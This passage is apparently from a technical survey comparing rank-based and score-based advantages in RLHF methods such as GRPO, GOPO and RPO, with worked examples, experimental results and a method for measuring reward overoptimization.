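where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected response. The pairs with the highest values caused the largest falls in the likelihood of preferred responses, and those with the lowest values caused it to rise. In the refusal experiment, adding a fine-tuning term prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest values, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate more. This filter uses the policy's hidden vectors and not the reward model's scores, so a developer can remove pairs that are too similar without making the training data depend on score magnitudes. It would catch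 a near-tie such as A and B only if the two responses are also alike in the policy's representation.

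## Using ranks as weights in policy-gradient training

A ranking loss compares the likelihoods of several responses, whereas a policy gradient weights each response by its advantage. GRPO computes the advantage by standardizing scores across the group of responses to the same prompt. Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) computes it from the response's rank alone and is otherwise the same as GRPO.

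### Evenly spaced weights

Choi and colleagues give the best of $n$ responses an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and space the others evenly in between. The response with rank $\rho$ gets

$$A = 2 - (\rho - 1)\,\frac{4}{n-1}.$$

The end points were chosen to match two standard deviations of a standardized score. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, so it cannot change the ranking.

| | A | B | C | D |
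|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.4 | −7.0 |
| GRPO | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.13 | −1.67 |
| GOPO | 2 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −2 |
| GOPO, rescaled to GRPO's average square | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

Under GRPO, D accounts for 70 percent of the sum of squared advantages. Under GOPO, it accounts for 45 percent, the same as A. The sign of C's advantage also changes. GRPO makes C slightly more likely, only because D's score is so low, while GOPO makes C less likely whatever D's score is.

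GRPO already limits an outlier's own weight, since no standardized score in a group of $n$ can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$ in size, or 2.65 for eight responses. The outlier does more harm by shrinking the differences between the other responses' advantages. If one of eight responses scores far below the rest, the other seven all get an advantage of about 0.38, while GOPO still gives them clearly different advantages.

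GOPO also gives nearly equal responses very different advantages. The gap between A's and B's advantages is 0.05 under GRPO and 1.33 under GOPO, 27 times as large. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) proves for a simplified policy that this gap controls how far one update separates two responses. Yet by the reward model's estimate, B is better than A 45 percent of the time. Averaging GOPO's advantages for A and B over many such comparisons would give a gap of only 0.13.

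Random errors on near-ties partly cancel over many prompts, but a consistent bias does not. If a reward model adds 0.2 to the longer of two equally good responses, length decides their order every time, and GOPO weights that 0.2 gap as heavily as it would a larger one. GRPO has a milder form of this problem because it divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences when all the scores in a group are close. In a group with both large and small gaps, the small ones stay small. Choi and colleagues intend the amplification and describe the small differences as reliable, but under the Bradley–Terry model they are the least reliable part of the ranking.

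If a checker marks answers only as right or wrong, the formula also gives two right answers different advantages, depending on how the developer breaks the tie, though they deserve the same one. Choi and colleagues propose GOPO for tasks without such a checker. The slightly earlier *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) uses ranks to adjust the reward for correctness when answers are checkable, and as the whole reward when they are not.

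### GOPO against GRPO

Choi and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarization, chat and instruction following. At each step, they sampled eight responses to each of 128 prompts. For summarization and chat, GPT-5 compared the GOPO and GRPO models after the same number of training steps. It picked a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the model that won a majority of them won the comparison. The table averages GOPO's win rates over three sampling temperatures.

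| Model | Summaries, all checkpoints | Summaries, last | Chat, all checkpoints | Chat, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 56% | 53% | 57% |

Individual win rates range from 46 to 62 percent, and most lie between 50 and 60. GOPO has a modest lead in every row.

GOPO also trained faster. On summarization, it matched GRPO's best reward on held-out prompts at step 100 of 200 with the 8B model and at step 250 of 500 with the 1.7B model. On chat with the 8B model, it took 125 of 200 steps to do so. GPT-5 judged these early GOPO checkpoints about as good as GRPO's final ones, with win rates of 52 or 53 percent.

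The two results may partly overlap, because a method that learns faster is ahead at any given step even if both methods would end in the same place. If speed explains the lead, the lead should shrink as the slower method catches up. It does shrink for the 4B model's summaries, from 56 percent over the first four checkpoints to 51 percent over the last six. For the 8B model on chat, the lead at the end is larger than its average, so speed may not be the whole explanation.

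### Larger steps or better ones

The paper's own theorem suggests one reason for the speed. If the responses' contributions to the gradient are uncorrelated and equally variable, the expected squared noise in the gradient is proportional to the average squared advantage. For GRPO that average is always 1. For GOPO it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i^2 = \frac{4(n+1)}{3(n-1)},$$

which is 2.22 for four responses, 1.71 for eight, and close to 4/3 for very large groups. The KL divergence produced by a small step grows roughly with the square of the step's length. Choi and colleagues therefore expect GOPO to move away from the reference policy faster than GRPO, and their measurements on summarization agree.

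Part of this comes from choosing 2 as the end point. Dividing the weights for eight responses by 1.31, the square root of 1.71, would make them run from 1.53 to −1.53. They would still depend only on the order of the responses, but the theorem would no longer predict any extra noise. Comparing GRPO with training that uses these rescaled weights would separate the effect of using ranks from the effect of using larger weights.

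A rough calculation suggests that larger advantages don't fully explain GOPO's faster progress. If GOPO followed GRPO's path with steps 1.31 times as long, it would reach GRPO's step-200 result at about step 153, but the 8B model reached it at step 100 or 125. The theorem's link to KL divergence also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient. Even with Adam, larger advantages weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, much as dividing $\beta$ by 1.31 would.

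The rest of the difference must come from the spacing of the weights. When scores follow a bell curve, evenly spaced ranks and standardized scores correlate at about 0.98 in large groups. Any benefit from the spacing would therefore come mostly from groups with outliers or lopsided scores, such as A to D.

The experiments don't compare GOPO and GRPO at equal KL divergence. Choi and colleagues describe KL as a budget and use it to decide how long to train the larger models, stopping when the GOPO model reaches the KL that the 1.7B model reached in 500 steps. This makes the model sizes roughly comparable but not the two methods, because GRPO trains for the same number of steps and its KL grows more slowly. GOPO may therefore gain more quality per nat of KL, or may only move away from the starting model faster.

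They also have no gold reward to track during training. The reward on held-out prompts comes from the reward model used in training, so it is still the proxy. GPT-5 is an independent judge, but it compares GOPO only with GRPO, so GOPO could stay ahead while both get worse. Comparing every checkpoint with the starting model would reveal a decline. The instruction-following test is the closest to a gold reward, because a program checks constraints such as a ban on commas. GOPO's best checkpoint beat GRPO's on that test, but comparing only the best checkpoints leaves out any later decline.

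### Rewards built from comparisons

Some reward models produce no useful magnitudes. A generative reward model is a language model that takes two responses, writes out its reasoning and names the better one. Developers who want a score usually use the probability the model assigns to that verdict. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that these probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 when the model writes out its reasoning first. In a version that rated one response at a time, 88 percent of them were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

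Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) bases each response's reward on how many comparisons it wins. In the first version, the model compares every pair of responses in the group, and each response's reward is 0.1 times its number of wins. In the second, the model compares each response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses from the reference policy, and the reward is 0.1 times the number of anchors it beats.

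Wang and colleagues argue that a reward should preserve the order of responses and have gaps proportional to the gaps in quality. With such a reward, GRPO's standardization yields exactly the advantages that true quality would give. This is a direct objection to GOPO, because an ideal update would barely separate A from B if they were nearly equal in quality. But the argument concerns ideal rewards. Whether real scores work better than ranks depends on how distorted the score gaps are.

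Counting wins within a group also fails to measure reliably how much better one response is than another. Whenever the verdicts fit a single order, four responses get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, however close some of them are, although Wang and colleagues reason that a much better response beats more of its rivals. After GRPO's standardization these counts become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, which are GOPO's weights on a smaller scale. The gaps can be uneven only if the verdicts contradict each other, for example if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An optional step removes such cycles and makes the rewards evenly spaced again. Leaving it out lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.6 points with a 3B reward model and by 1.9 with an 8B one, perhaps because contradictory verdicts are mostly noise.

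Win probabilities would preserve more of the gaps between scores than ranks do. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the expected numbers of wins for A to D are 2.49, 2.37, 1.14 and 0.00, which standardize to 0.97, 0.86, −0.36 and −1.48. The gap between A and B stays small, and lowering D's score further would barely change the weights. Like the labels in LiPO-λ, these weights depend on score magnitudes, but only to a limited extent.

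The anchors also retain some information about score gaps, because two similar responses tend to beat the same anchors. The share of anchors a response beats estimates its calibrated reward, which compares the response with those of the reference policy. Once every response in a group beats every anchor, all the rewards are at their maximum and GRPO gets no training signal from that prompt.

The main experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight anchors and groups of eight. These results are for a policy that reasons before it answers and was trained with 8B reward models.

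| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model's score | 33.2% | 8.2 hours |
| Generative model's probability | 35.8% | 10.5 hours |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 13.2 hours |
| Anchors beaten | 39.4% | 10.6 hours |
| Anchors beaten, majority of 8 votes | 41.3% | 11.8 hours |

Extra computation does not explain the gain. With 3B reward models and equal numbers of queries, the probability method reached at most 32.8 percent, compared with 36.4 for wins within the group and 35.8 for anchors. The results show that ranks are better than probabilities that have collapsed to the extremes. They are weaker evidence that ranks are better than an ordinary reward model's scores, because only the generative model also learned from written explanations. Wang and colleagues also selected each run's best checkpoint on validation prompts, which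 would hide late overoptimization.

Reward scale can easily matter again when wins are combined with another reward. In these runs, Wang and colleagues add 1 for correct formatting when the policy reasons first. At 0.1 per win, a badly formatted response that beats all seven rivals gets 0.7, while a well-formatted one that beats none gets 1. They found that performance was stable at 0.05 to 0.5 per win and declined above 1, which they attribute to amplified noise. But if wins were the only reward, standardization would completely cancel the effect of the amount per win, so a more likely cause is that large win rewards outweigh the formatting reward.

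### When a reward depends on the rest of the group

A response's number of wins depends on the other responses in its group. This undermines the usual justification for GRPO, which is that subtracting the group's mean reward reduces noise without changing the expected update. That is true only if a response doesn't affect the rewards of the others.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what happens otherwise. Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward that response $y$ can expect, and $\text{ext}(y)$ the total reward that the other $n-1$ responses can expect when $y$ is in their group. If GRPO only subtracts the mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, its expected update is proportional to

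$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\text{own}(y) - \frac{\text{ext}(y)}{n-1}\Big)\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big].$$

The gradient of the group's average reward has $+\,\text{ext}(y)$ instead. GRPO therefore favours responses that lower the rewards of the others, which works against rewards meant to make a group varied. A bonus for differing from other responses has no effect in groups of two, and only 3/7 of its proper weight in groups of eight. One experiment trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of answers to opinion surveys. With groups of two, GRPO made the model give the majority answer almost every time, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Team-GRPO, a corrected method that credits each response with its effect on the whole group, lowered the error to 0.08.

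Win rates are a special case because their sum is fixed, so one response can gain only if others lose. The group's average win rate is therefore always one half, and its true gradient is zero. GRPO still follows each response's own win rate, with a weight of $n/(n-1)$, or 8/7 in groups of eight. Gao, Shi and colleagues call this weight harmless when the win rate is the only reward, since it changes only the size of the step. Training on ranks needs this competition between responses, since Team-GRPO would give every response an advantage of exactly zero.

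The same reasoning applies to GOPO, where a response that outranks a share $w$ of the others gets an advantage of $4w - 2$. Averaged over the possible groups, $w$ equals the within-prompt quantile $u$, so the expected advantage is $4u - 2$ for any $n$. GOPO therefore raises the probability that the policy's response scores higher under the reward model than a response from the current policy. The comparison responses improve along with the policy, so half of the responses always get a positive advantage, and the advantages do not shrink as the scores rise. Without a KL penalty, the advantages keep pushing the policy toward higher-scoring responses as long as its responses differ in score.

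Gao, Shi and colleagues also compare methods at equal KL divergence, which the GOPO experiments do not. On open-ended prompts with groups of two, GRPO reached a KL divergence of 123 and Team-GRPO 54. On a measure that combines quality with variety, Team-GRPO led by 1.16 points at equal steps and 0.84 at equal KL. With groups of eight, it led by 0.56 at equal steps and 0.62 at equal KL. Comparing at equal KL can thus shrink or enlarge a lead, and there is no way to know in advance which it would do for GOPO.

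### Improving the order itself

Rank-based weights are wrong when the reward model misorders the responses. GOPO does not address this problem, but *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce misordering in machine translation. Its reward model takes all the candidate translations at once and writes a comparison, a ranking and a set of scores that follow the ranking. GRPO then standardizes those scores, so their magnitudes still affect the weights.

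Yang and colleagues found that generative models that score translations separately often give several the same top score, which leaves GRPO no difference to learn from. They tested ranking accuracy on sentences full of idioms and slang, where the model had to prefer an expert's translation to a weaker model's. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 51 percent of the time when it scored translations separately and 89 percent when it saw them together. For models with 7 billion parameters trained for the task, the figures were 38 and 74 percent, and a Bradley–Terry reward model reached 59. Ties count as errors, so some failures are equal scores rather than wrong preferences. Averaged over all the external tests, the model that saw translations together led the Bradley–Terry model by only 2.3 points.

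The difference was much larger when these models supplied the reward for GRPO. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter translation model on ten languages, using reward models trained only on Chinese and English. A separate language model graded translations from English into seven other languages.

| Reward used in GRPO | Grade |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.7 |
| Bradley–Terry model | 64.9 |
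| Generative model, one translation at a time | 8.2 |
| GRRM, all translations together | 83.9 |

With the two reward models that score translations separately, the policy learned to answer in English even when the task called for another language. Those models evidently scored English text too highly, and ranking the translations by the same scores would have preserved the error. Both rewards improved the policy on Chinese-to-English translation, where English is the correct output language.

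Yang and colleagues acknowledge that judging translations only against each other gives the best of a bad group a high score. GOPO has the same limitation, since it gives the top response an advantage of 2 even if all eight responses are in the wrong language. Yang and colleagues suggest adding a check on absolute quality, which would require a standard that holds across groups.

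## Testing whether training withstands badly scaled scores

A method that uses only the order of the scores is unaffected by monotone distortions, which leave that order unchanged. Many errors in real scores do change the order, so how much the method helps depends on which errors occur. A developer can test this by corrupting one reward model's scores in known ways and training again on each version.

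### Four ways to corrupt the scores

Every run starts from the same policy, uses the same prompts and samples the same number of responses. The uncorrupted scores serve as the gold reward. Each method gets one clean run, trained on uncorrupted scores, and the harm from a corruption is how far the corrupted run's gold reward falls below the clean run's at the same KL divergence. Comparing each method with its own clean run removes differences between methods that are unrelated to the corruption. GRPO and GOPO are a good pair for this test if GOPO's weights are rescaled to have the same mean square as GRPO's, because the two then differ only in how they turn scores into advantages.

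The table shows four corruptions of the scores for responses A to D. The constant adds 4 to every score, and the monotone stretch replaces each score $r$ with $e^r$. The noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, here −0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9. The length bias adds 0.01 for each token beyond the fiftieth, assuming A and D have 50 tokens, B has 90 and C has 350.

| Corruption | Scores of A, B, C, D | GRPO advantages | Rescaled GOPO advantages |
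|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1, 2.9, 0.4, −7.0 | 0.79, 0.74, 0.13, −1.67 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Constant | 7.1, 6.9, 4.4, −3.0 | 0.79, 0.74, 0.13, −1.67 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Monotone stretch | 22.2, 18.2, 1.5, 0.001 | 1.19, 0.78, −0.91, −1.06 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Noise | 2.6, 3.5, 0.7, −7.9 | 0.64, 0.84, 0.22, −1.69 | 0.45, 1.34, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Length bias | 3.1, 3.3, 3.4, −7.0 | 0.54, 0.58, 0.61, −1.73 | −0.45, 0.45, 1.34, −1.34 |

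The constant changes neither method's advantages. It does affect methods that compare scores across prompts or with a fixed threshold, and PPO until the value function learns to predict the shift. Adding the constant is still a useful check on the code of an order-only method, because with the same random seed the corrupted and clean runs should be practically identical. Rounding can make them differ. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, values between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so adding 100 to the scores of A and B would round both to 103 and create a tie.

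The stretch also does not change GOPO's advantages, but it turns C's GRPO advantage from slightly positive to strongly negative. GRPO cancels a stretch only if it is uniform. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not cancel even a uniform stretch because, as *Range-GRPO* (2026) explains, it does not divide by the standard deviation.

Noise can change the order of the scores, so methods that use only the order aren't guaranteed to withstand it. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, A and B swap places 44 percent of the time, A and C about 3 percent, and C and D almost never. Because the noise mostly swaps responses with nearly equal scores, the original score of the response that best-of-4 picks falls by only about 0.1 on average. GOPO is more sensitive, since a swap with B lowers A's advantage from 1.34 to 0.45. The same noise typically moves A's GRPO advantage by about 0.2, because GRPO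 divides the noise by a standard deviation that D's low score has inflated.

Rare but very large errors have the opposite effect. If an error added 50 to C's score, both methods would favour C most. GRPO would also give A an advantage of −0.41, making it less likely, while GOPO would still make A more likely.

The length bias does not average out, and in the example it puts C first. Best-of-4 then selects C, whose original score is 0.4, and GOPO makes A less likely. GRPO gives A, B and C almost equal advantages, because a bias of 3 points is small compared with the gap between C and D. A method that uses magnitudes can therefore resist a small bias better than one that uses only the order, although both would drift toward longer responses over many updates.

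### RAFT and PPO with noisy scores

Dong and colleagues ran part of such a test. They expected RAFT to be less sensitive than PPO to wrongly scaled scores, and they first checked their reward model's calibration by comparing the win probabilities implied by its score gaps with how often the human labels agreed. The implied probabilities were too extreme, since the actual rate was higher than the low predictions and lower than the high ones.

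This pattern means that the gaps were too wide on average. For example, if the higher-scored response is predicted to win 95 percent of the time but wins only 85 percent, the gap between the two scores should be about 1.7 instead of 3. If the same factor corrects every gap, the error doesn't affect GRPO, which cancels the factor, and it only makes the KL penalty in PPO weaker than intended. An order-only method has a clear advantage over GRPO only if the correction differs between large and small gaps. An average over all prompts can also hide errors that go in opposite directions on different prompts.

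Noise in the scores can also cause overconfidence. Random error widened the gap in many of the pairs with the widest gaps, so the predicted probabilities for these pairs are too extreme. Ranking the responses does not remove this error.

Dong and colleagues then added noise to the scores in three ways to imitate systems such as Llama 2, which had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. When a classifier or a written rule chooses how to combine their scores, its mistakes become errors in the final score.

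| Noise scheme | What it adds to the score |
|---|---|
| Every response | normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 |
| Some prompts | with probability 0.2, the same noise plus a shift shared by all responses to the prompt |
| Some responses | with probability 0.2, the same noise plus a shift drawn separately for each response |

The shift is chosen at random from −0.75, −0.25, 0.5 and 1. RAFT sampled 32 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1.0. The training curves show the reward without the added noise. With noise, PPO converged much more slowly and reached a lower true reward. When the noise included shifts, PPO also settled on a different model. RAFT stayed close to its noise-free run.

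A rough calculation explains why noise of this size does little damage to RAFT. Let the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and let the noise have standard deviation $\tau$. If $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal values, the average true score of the selected response is

$$\mu + \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}\; s\,m_n.$$

Before training, the best of 8 responses scored 2.48 on average and the best of 32 scored 3.43, which implies that $s$ is about 1.5. At that value, noise on every response removes about 17 percent of the gain from selection. The best of 32 falls to about 2.90, roughly what the best of 14 would score without noise. Noise on some responses removes only about 6 percent of the gain. Noise on some prompts removes only about 3 percent, because a shift shared by all responses to a prompt does not change their order.

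Much of RAFT's stability therefore comes from having 32 responses to choose from. PPO sampled only one response per prompt, so shifting scores by prompt was the same as shifting them by response. Its value function was also trained on the noisy scores. A comparison with GRPO at $n = 32$ would separate the effect of using ranks from that of sampling more responses. RAFT may also become more sensitive to noise later in training. If the policy's responses become so alike that $s$ falls to 0.5, the same noise removes 55 percent of the gain.

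The noise was also random, whereas the most worrying errors are systematic. The shifts averaged only 0.025 over all responses and were unrelated to length, style or anything else a policy could learn to exploit. The reward model's preference for emoji in an early RAFT run was a systematic error, and ranking did not stop it.

None of the schemes stretches the scores, so the experiment does not test calibration. Dong and colleagues left its effect as a hypothesis for later work. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, still list the effect of calibration on fine-tuning language models as a question for future research. They measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models were usually more accurate. The correlation was weakest on mathematics and on instructions with precise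 constraints, where a small mistake can make a response completely wrong.

### What magnitudes add

The main argument for using score magnitudes concerns near-ties, which Choi and colleagues' method separates as sharply as clear wins. RRC argues that gaps in reward should match gaps in quality, so that training does not push nearly equal responses apart.

Nvidia built this idea into reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which it used to train a model with 340 billion parameters. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) notes that some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, while others were much worse. DPO keeps widening the gap in both cases, so it can make the policy unlearn good responses. RPO instead trains the gap in DPO's implicit reward $s$ to match the reward model's gap:

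$$L_{\text{RPO}} = \mathbb{D}\big[\,s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)\;\big\|\;\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

Here $\eta$ sets the scale of the scores. Nvidia defined $\mathbb{D}[a\|b]$ as the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $\sigma(b)$ and $\sigma(a)$. Its derivative with respect to $a$ is $\sigma(a) - \sigma(b)$. At the start of training $a$ is zero, so with $\eta = 1$ the loss pushes A above B with a strength of 0.05 and A above D with a strength of 0.50. DPO would use a strength of 0.50 for both pairs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, show that DPO is the special case in which the target gap is infinite.

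RPO is not very sensitive to errors in large score gaps. If D's score were −2.0 instead of −7.0, the initial push between A and D would still be 0.49. Errors in small gaps affect it more. Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the push between A and B from 0.05 to 0.38, close to DPO's. Lowering $\eta$ can correct for this scaling if the factor is the same for every prompt.

Nvidia trained its model with DPO and then with three rounds of RPO.

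| Benchmark | After DPO | After one round of RPO | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 88.5 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.1 | 70.7 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 |

Every score rose after RPO, but this is weak evidence that using reward magnitudes helps. RPO started from the DPO model and used 300,000 examples, selected with a looser quality filter than DPO's 160,000. No run continued DPO on the larger dataset, so the extra data and training could account for much of the gain.

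Sun, Zhang and colleagues designed a cleaner experiment. They use a large reward model as the ground truth, both to label responses to 120,000 prompts and to score the trained policies. This lets them change the loss, the number of responses or the quality of the reward model separately. They report that an online version of RPO, which samples new responses during training, outperformed existing methods. However, when the training targets are the ground-truth model's own scores, the gaps between scores are correct by definition. This is the best case for methods that use the size of those gaps, so the setup would test robustness only if the training scores were distorted.

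Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LIRE*, put magnitudes into a loss over a whole list. They turn the policy's likelihoods for the $n$ responses into probabilities $P_j$ that add up to 1, and maximize the average reward under those probabilities. In practice they first pass the rewards through a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum:

$$L_{\text{LIRE}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} P_j\,R_j, \qquad R_j = \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}}.$$

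For A to D, the values of $R$ are 0.53, 0.43, 0.04 and 0.00. If all four responses were equally likely under the policy, the loss would raise the probabilities of A and B by similar amounts and lower those of C and D by similar amounts. It hardly matters whether D's score is −7.0 or −2.0. An error in the top score matters much more, because a large enough score gets nearly all the weight. Zhu and colleagues chose the softmax to reduce the influence of different reward scales, but it only removes the effect of adding a constant to every score. If the scores were ten times larger, A would get 0.88 and B 0.12.

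On the Helpful and Harmless dataset, LIRE had the highest average win rate according to two reward models, and DPO was second. One of these reward models had also supplied the training scores, so part of LIRE's lead was to be expected. LIRE uses the magnitudes of the scores, which DPO does not, but it also differs from DPO in having no reference policy in its loss.

An extremely low score has little extra effect under LiPO-λ's win probabilities, RPO's logistic function or LIRE's softmax. LiPO-λ gained from its label values, while PRO gained almost nothing from raw score differences. Score magnitudes therefore seem more useful after a transformation that limits large gaps and keeps small ones small.

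### How large the wrong gaps are

This approach still needs score gaps that are roughly right. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with one trained on graded judgments, in which annotators also marked how much better a response was. The second model learns thresholds that divide the score gap into levels such as "slightly better". Both models started from Llama-3.1-8B, were trained on the same dataset and were tested on the same benchmark. When a model put a pair in the wrong order, the paper measured how much higher it scored the worse response.

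| Reward model | Misordered pairs | Average wrong gap | Largest wrong gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 433 | 3.83 | about 20 |
| Trained on graded judgments | 282 | 0.50 | about 2.5 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 3.83 in favor of the worse response means 98 percent confidence that it is better. A method that uses score magnitudes would give such mistakes a strong influence on training. Using ranks would limit the weight of a response wrongly scored 20 points ahead, but would still put it first if the error lifted it above all the others.

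The two models' wrong gaps are not directly comparable, because the graded model's loss includes a penalty that keeps its thresholds, and therefore its scores, small. Shrinking all of a model's scores also shrinks its wrong gaps. Dividing each wrong gap by the typical spread of the model's scores would give a fairer comparison. The 35 percent fall in the number of misordered pairs does not depend on scale.

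In another experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether the gap between two scores indicates the strength of a preference. They froze the scores of three reward models trained with common modifications of the Bradley–Terry loss, then fitted thresholds that converted each gap into one of seven levels. On 448 new pairs, the best of these models predicted the annotators' exact level 16.1 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent for uniform random guessing. Learning the thresholds together with the scores raised this to 29.7 percent, and 72.5 percent of predictions were within one level. The gaps in ordinary reward models can therefore contain very little information about strength, but better training data and a suitable loss can add some.

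A developer can also try to repair the scores. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, penalized the reward model when the scores in a training batch did not add up to zero, which discourages extreme values. They used the repaired models with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each score with the average of the other responses' scores. On AlpacaEval 2, responses became 40 percent shorter and the win rate rose by 7 percent. The penalty also made the reward models more accurate, so the gain may come from better ordering of the responses as well as from fewer extreme scores. Training an order-only method on scores from the reward models with and without the penalty would separate these effects.

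### Which wrong rankings harm training

The analysis by Shang and colleagues suggests that Yang and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that any ranking inversion gives GRPO a misleading gradient. In Shang's simplified setting, policy gradient generally makes a response more likely only if its score is above the policy's average. Suppose A and B keep their scores, but C gets −3.0 and D gets −2.0. The average is then 0.25, so training lowers the probability of both C and D, and putting them in the wrong order does little harm.

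Shang and colleagues use this result to define harm-aware ranking accuracy. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts a mistake whenever a worse response scores at least as high as the preferred one. The harm-aware version forgives the mistake if all the worse responses score below the policy's average. With $y^+$ as the preferred response, $y_k^-$ as the worse ones and $\bar V$ as the estimated average, a ranking counts as correct when

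$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\, \bar V(x)\big\}.$$

The measure depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a developer has to sample responses to estimate $\bar V$. To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using RLOO and 13 reward models. A separate reward model served as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some cases.

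Part of the remaining variation could come from score magnitudes, because RLOO, unlike GOPO, can train differently on two reward models that rank every response identically. Repeating the experiment with GOPO would test this. If ranking accuracy on the policy's own responses predicted the results much better than it did with RLOO, magnitudes would explain part of the difference between reward models. Ranking errors among the highest-scoring responses would probably matter most, especially for best-of-$n$.

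In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, a wrongly low score sped up training. The best response had a true score of 1, a mediocre but much likelier one had 0.8, and the rest had −1. Training on the true scores stalled on the mediocre response, but when its score was lowered to −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. A score of −0.9 would presumably work almost as well and would preserve the order. A test of monotone rescalings should therefore include some that widen the gaps near the top and some that narrow them, since widening may help training and narrowing may harm it.

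The spacing of scores also mattered for a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that satisfied both could teach both. There were exceptions, and both kinds of reward tended to work when the constraints were about equally easy at the start.

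### When to use the order and when to use magnitudes

A developer can choose between the two by collecting human comparisons of the policy's own responses and plotting the win rate against the score gap. The plot should show each kind of prompt separately, because opposite errors can cancel out in an average.

Magnitudes are the better choice if the win rate rises steadily with the score gap, and does so similarly for each kind of prompt. They are most useful when many responses are nearly equal in quality or the reward model has small biases, because ranks can turn a tiny difference into a large one. Passing the gaps through a logistic function limits the effect of extreme scores. Magnitudes also work well for scores with a meaningful scale, such as the share of software tests a program passes, if partial success is worth rewarding.

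Training on the order of scores is safer if larger score gaps do not bring higher win rates, if the scale changes from prompt to prompt in ways that standardization cannot correct, or if a few scores are wildly wrong. It also suits a developer who expects to replace the reward model during a project, because the settings would not need to change with the new model's scale. Sampling many responses per prompt and keeping only the best reduces the harm from random noise, and ignoring pairs that are only one rank apart reduces the influence of near-ties.

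Neither choice is enough if the higher-scoring response is often judged worse when it is longer or has some other feature that the reward model favours. The developer then has to correct the reward model or filter the responses for that feature before training.

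## Measuring overoptimization

A reward model that sometimes ranks a poor response first can still be useful for training, up to a certain amount of optimization. To find that amount, a developer has to track the gold reward as well as the proxy reward during training.

### Scoring checkpoints with a gold measure

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for such measurements in 2022. A developer who follows it

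1. chooses a gold measure, such as human judges, a program that checks answers, or a reward model much larger than the proxy;
2. uses the gold measure to label pairs of responses, and trains the proxy reward model on those labels;
3. optimizes the policy against the proxy, saving checkpoints along the way;
4. samples responses to held-out prompts from each checkpoint and scores them with both measures;
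5. plots both averages against the KL divergence from the reference policy.

Overoptimization begins where the gold curve starts to fall while the proxy curve is still rising. The two scores have different units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

Best-of-$n$ needs no checkpoints, because one large pool of responses gives the result for every smaller $n$. In a pool of $K$ responses without ties, the response that outscores exactly $j-1$ others is the highest-scoring of $n$ randomly drawn responses with probability $\binom{j-1}{n-1}/\binom{K}{n}$. Suppose the gold measure gives A to D the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, so the response the proxy scores highest is really a poor one. The averages are then as follows.

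| $n$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | −0.15 | 2.58 | 3.05 | 3.10 |
| Gold reward | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

With two responses, selection helps slightly, because A is often absent from the draw and B or C wins. With four, A always wins.

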